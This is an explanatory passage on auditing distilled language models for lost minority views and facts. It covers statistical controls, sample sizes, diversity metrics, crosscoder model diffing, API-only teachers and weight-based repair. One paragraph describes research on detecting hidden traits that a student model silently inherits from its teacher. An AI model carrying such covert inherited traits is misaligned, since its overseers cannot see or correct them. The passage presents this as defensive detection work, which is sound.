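Comparing one distilled model with one undistilled model isn't enough to be sure that distillation caused a gap, because two training runs with different random starting weights can produce different gaps. If the developer never trained an undistilled version, the auditor can substitute a public model of similar size, but differences in training text will make the effect of distillation harder to isolate.

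Raw agreement is also hard to interpret without a control. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first can agree with the third on at most 60% of questions, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%, although neither learned from it. As a control, the researchers trained extra students on a different teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

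*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of how to detect distillation, handles this issue item by item. It compares a suspect model with two groups of models, one fine-tuned on the teacher's reasoning and the other on different answers to the same problems. Every model does well on an easy problem, so only the difference between the groups indicates the teacher's influence. An auditor could use the same design and count a low score as a distillation loss only if undistilled models score higher on that item.

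### Comparing answers item by item

For each item, the auditor collects many replies from each model, sorts them by answer and compares each answer's share across models. The prompts and temperature must be the same for every model, and a multiple-choice question should appear with its options in several orders. Average KL barely changes when a rare answer disappears, so it is a poor substitute for this comparison.

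Patterns are easier to see when the auditor groups items by their rarity in an outside source, such as a survey or a count of documents. Grouping items by the teacher's certainty is also useful, because He and colleagues found that students learned facts more slowly where the teacher was uncertain.

If an auditor uses the same teacher replies to choose which views to check and to measure how common they are, the audit will show losses that don't exist. Suppose 1,000 views each appear in 0.1% of both models' replies, and the auditor takes 1,000 replies from each model. About 630 of the views will appear at least once in the teacher's replies, an average of 1.6 times each. Those same views will appear an average of once each in the student's replies. They will seem to be 37% less common in the student, even though they are equally common in both models. The auditor can avoid this error by measuring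 the chosen views on a fresh set of teacher replies.

The auditor should then read the cases where the models disagree, because some apparent losses may be faults in the test. Hooker and colleagues found such cases by comparing the most common predictions of compressed and uncompressed image classifiers, which doesn't require correct labels. About a fifth of the images they found had wrong or inadequate labels. This method compares only top answers, so it would miss "weekends only" falling from 10% to 2%.

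### How many replies are enough?

If a view never appears in $n$ independent replies, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$, or about 1% for 300 replies. This is weak evidence that the view has gone, because a view that appears on average once in 200 replies would have a 22% chance of not appearing in 300.

Detecting a decline takes more replies. For a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number needed from each model is about

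$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Fall in a view's share | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 10% to 2% | 130 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |

An auditor can reduce the number of replies needed by testing rare views as a group. Suppose 40 views each have a 0.3% share, 12% in total, and the student halves them all. Detecting the fall in one view would take almost 16,000 replies per model, but detecting the fall in the total would take about 350. However, the total doesn't show which views declined, and it could stay the same if some vanished while others became more common.

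Testing many views at once also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 views at the 5% level and none has changed, about ten will appear to have changed. A common correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but detecting a fall from 2% to 1% then takes about 6,000 replies instead of 2,300.

An auditor can do less testing by checking all 200 views once and retesting only the flagged ones on new replies. This reduces the expected number of false alarms from ten to about 0.5. But a real loss must be flagged both times, so the chance of catching it drops from 80% to 64%.

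These figures apply to only one question. An auditor can collect 2,300 replies about the main street and learn nothing about how the student handles a dispute over a school or a mosque. To support a general claim about minority views, an auditor needs to ask many different questions, because replies to the same question aren't independent evidence for it.

### Unsaid or unknown?

If the audit shows that the student no longer mentions weekend closures, the next step is to test whether it can still produce an argument for them.

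The simplest test is to ask the student directly for the strongest case for closing the street on weekends. The auditor can mix the student's replies with arguments written by real supporters, then ask other supporters to rate them without knowing which are which. A second test uses a role prompt as a less explicit cue, such as asking for the opinion of a Saturday stallholder. If the student does well on the first test and badly on the second, it has kept the argument but no longer connects it with the people likely to make it.

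Multiple-choice questions are better suited to facts. A student that can't produce the year of a flood may still pick it from four options. Guessing would score 25% on average, so the student needs at least 33 correct answers out of 100 to make chance an unlikely explanation. The wrong options must be plausible, or the student can eliminate them without having learned the fact.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a more gradual test for reasoning. It reveals part of a correct solution, has the student continue from there several times, and records how often the student succeeds. An auditor could do the same with an argument for weekend closures. If the student can complete the argument from one sentence, it has probably kept the view. If it succeeds only after seeing nearly the whole argument, the result shows little because the prompt supplied the content.

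Brief retraining can reveal knowledge that no prompt brings out. The auditor trains the student on half of the missing facts and tests it on the other half. If recall of the untrained half rises from, say, 5% to 40%, the student must already have had those facts in some form, unless they can be worked out from the trained half. Improvement on the trained half isn't evidence of this, since the student may have learned those facts during retraining.

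Passing any of these tests is stronger evidence than failing, because a student that produces a good argument or an untaught fact hasn't lost it, while one that fails every test might still have succeeded with a better prompt. The auditor should run the same tests on the teacher and the undistilled model, because a question that all three fail can't show whether distillation removed anything.

### Measuring fidelity and diversity

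Sorting thousands of replies by hand takes a lot of work, but researchers have developed metrics that compare whole collections of text automatically. Fidelity measures how closely a collection resembles a reference set, while diversity measures how well it covers that set.

Wang, Manole and colleagues convert texts into embeddings and calculate two distances. The first, $a$, is the average distance from each evaluated text to the nearest reference text. The second, $b$, is the average distance the evaluated texts would have to move to match the whole reference set, including the share of each kind of text. Dividing by $\kappa$, the average distance between two random reference texts, gives

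$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-a/\kappa} \qquad\qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(b-a)/\kappa}$$

Suppose the townspeople's 50/30/20 split is the reference, the three opinions are equally far apart, and a student answers 70/30/0. Every reply matches a real opinion, so fidelity is a perfect 1. Diversity is 0.72 because a fifth of the replies give the first opinion instead of the third. But arguments for weekend closures share many words with arguments for full closure. If their embeddings were only a tenth as far apart, diversity would be 0.96, and an auditor could easily overlook the loss of a view held by a fifth of the town.

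In tests on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, the diversity score rose as Wang, Manole and colleagues included more of the ten topics in the reference set. Each added topic raised the score by only 0.013 to 0.025 on average, so an auditor would probably miss the loss of a view with a 1% share. On their synthetic mathematics datasets, diversity had a 0.97 correlation with the accuracy of models later trained on the data. The researchers had to create a synthetic reference set for this test because differences in style between human and generated problems would have obscured differences in content. An auditor who compares a student's replies with human writing faces the same difficulty.

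Older metrics have serious faults. In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics on simple artificial data where they knew how a good metric should score. Every metric failed many of the checks. When one broad cluster replaced two separate ones, all six diversity metrics failed the main criterion.

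Another check is closer to the loss of minority views. The researchers removed nine of the data's ten clusters, either one at a time or by gradually shrinking all nine together. Only two of the six diversity metrics, coverage and probabilistic recall, met the main criterion for both methods of removal. All twelve metrics failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. A change of opinion could look like this in an embedding if the topic, style and length stayed the same.

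The checks use artificial data, so a metric that fails them might still be useful in a particular setting. Räisä and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to do better in complex ones. They advise against using any of these metrics to judge a model's quality in absolute terms. They also found that scores depended on dataset size, sometimes even at around 10,000 examples. An auditor can use such metrics to choose between students or find topics worth checking, but a good score doesn't show that a student has kept a rare view.

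### Looking inside both models

Model diffing compares the internal activity of two models, which could reveal differences nobody thought to test for. One tool is a crosscoder, a network that learns a single list of features to describe both models' activity. A feature is a pattern of activity that appears in response to a certain kind of text, such as expressions of doubt.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models with different designs. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features that both models share, so the researchers reserved 5% of the features for each model alone. Comparing Qwen3-8B with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda-like answers, and weakening it made answers about Tiananmen Square more candid. In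 another pair, they found a mechanism they hadn't been looking for, which made the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

These results make diffing a promising source of leads, but most of the features assigned to only one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in every training run, while narrower ones on subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only some. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that a feature exclusive to one model doesn't mean the other lacks the concept. An auditor who found a feature for weekend closures only in the teacher would still need to run the behavioural tests on the student.

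In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a crosscoder to compare a 1.5-billion-parameter student before and after training with each of three teachers on mathematics problems. In all three cases, the activation frequency of more than 98% of the student's frequently used features changed by less than 20%. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mainly their own, and the student acquired none of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation mostly changes how a student uses features it already shares with the teacher.

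This suggests that when an answer is missing after on-policy distillation, the student is more likely to have kept the information than lost it. The evidence is weaker for rare knowledge, because the researchers counted a feature as lost only if it was active at least ten times in three million tokens before training and never afterwards. A feature that responds to one village's flood would probably be too rare to count. They also used an ordinary crosscoder, which may have missed some features that only the teacher had. With one of the teachers, the student's predictions hardly changed, so it is unsurprising that its features were stable.

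Another method compares weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, looked for hidden traits that a student had picked up from a teacher with the same base model. Such a trait stays consistent across the datasets a teacher generates, while the tasks vary. The researchers identified what the resulting weight changes had in common and recovered a teacher's preference for an animal without knowing in advance what the trait was. This method detects something the student gained, but it may not detect something the student lost.

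### When the teacher is available only through an API

Many teachers are available only through an API, a connection that accepts prompts and returns text. Wang points out that an auditor can still sample many replies, test when the teacher refuses, and compare how the models behave on difficult prompts. Counting answers works without access to the model's internals, but the cost adds up, because collecting 2,300 replies to each of 500 questions takes 1.15 million replies from the teacher alone.

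The auditor can't use model diffing without the teacher's internal activity, or brief retraining unless the provider offers it. The auditor also can't read the full probabilities, so in practice they can't detect a view with a share of one in a million. If the teacher never expresses a view, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the teacher lacks it, training suppressed it, or the provider's filters or hidden instructions blocked it.

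The provider may also change or withdraw the teacher model, which would prevent the auditor from comparing the student with its original teacher. A developer can reduce this problem by saving a large set of the teacher's replies at the time of distillation, including replies to outside test items. However, an auditor who later thinks of a new question still can't test the original teacher on it.

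According to *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), any claim that a student is indistinguishable from its teacher applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. An auditor can show that a student kept the views on a list, but not that it kept everything, no matter how many API queries the auditor makes.

### Repairing the student

The most direct way to fix a loss found by an audit is to distil again with better data. This is often impossible because the people who want to fix a released student don't have the original training text. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*.

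Their method uses pairs of better and worse answers, along with substitute text that stands in for the missing data. It looks for new weights that make the better answers more likely, subject to two penalties. One discourages changes in the student's predictions on the substitute text, and the other discourages large changes to the weights. To save computation, the researchers approximate the solution with a single step from the student's weights $\theta_0$:

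$$\theta = \theta_0 - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer pairs, $\beta$ sets the step size, and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on weight changes. The matrix $G$, estimated from 10,000 substitute examples, measures how strongly each weight change would affect the student's predictions, so the method makes smaller changes in directions that would disturb the student's other behaviour.

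Shubham and colleagues tested the method on six distilled students with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. One set of answer pairs covered common misconceptions, such as whether fortune cookies come from China or San Francisco, and the other covered everyday ethics. On pairs held back from training, the students' scores improved by 1.6% to 6.1% for truthfulness and 5.3% to 8.6% for ethics. Perplexity never rose by more than 1.6%, and in several cases it fell slightly. Changing the substitute text made little difference.

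These percentages are hard to interpret because they describe changes in log-odds. For the largest student, the truthfulness score, where lower is better, fell from 5.25 to 4.93. That direction suggests the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of the worse answer against the better one. If so, those odds fell by about 27%, but the worse answer remained far more likely.

The study also gives no scores for the teachers, so it can't show that distillation caused the problems the method reduced. It doesn't compare the method with a simpler one, such as ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs. It's good evidence that a small correction is possible without much damage to average predictions, but not that this method is the best way to make one.

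The method would have further problems with minority views. The penalty protects only behaviour that appears in the substitute text, so if that text contains few minority views, repairing one could damage others without much effect on perplexity. Restoring "weekends only" to 10% also requires a target share, but answer pairs specify only which answer is better. A developer could instead fine-tune on many people's answers to the same question, as in Spectrum Tuning. To restore a forgotten fact, the developer needs a text that contains it, and would have to find one elsewhere if the teacher is no longer available.
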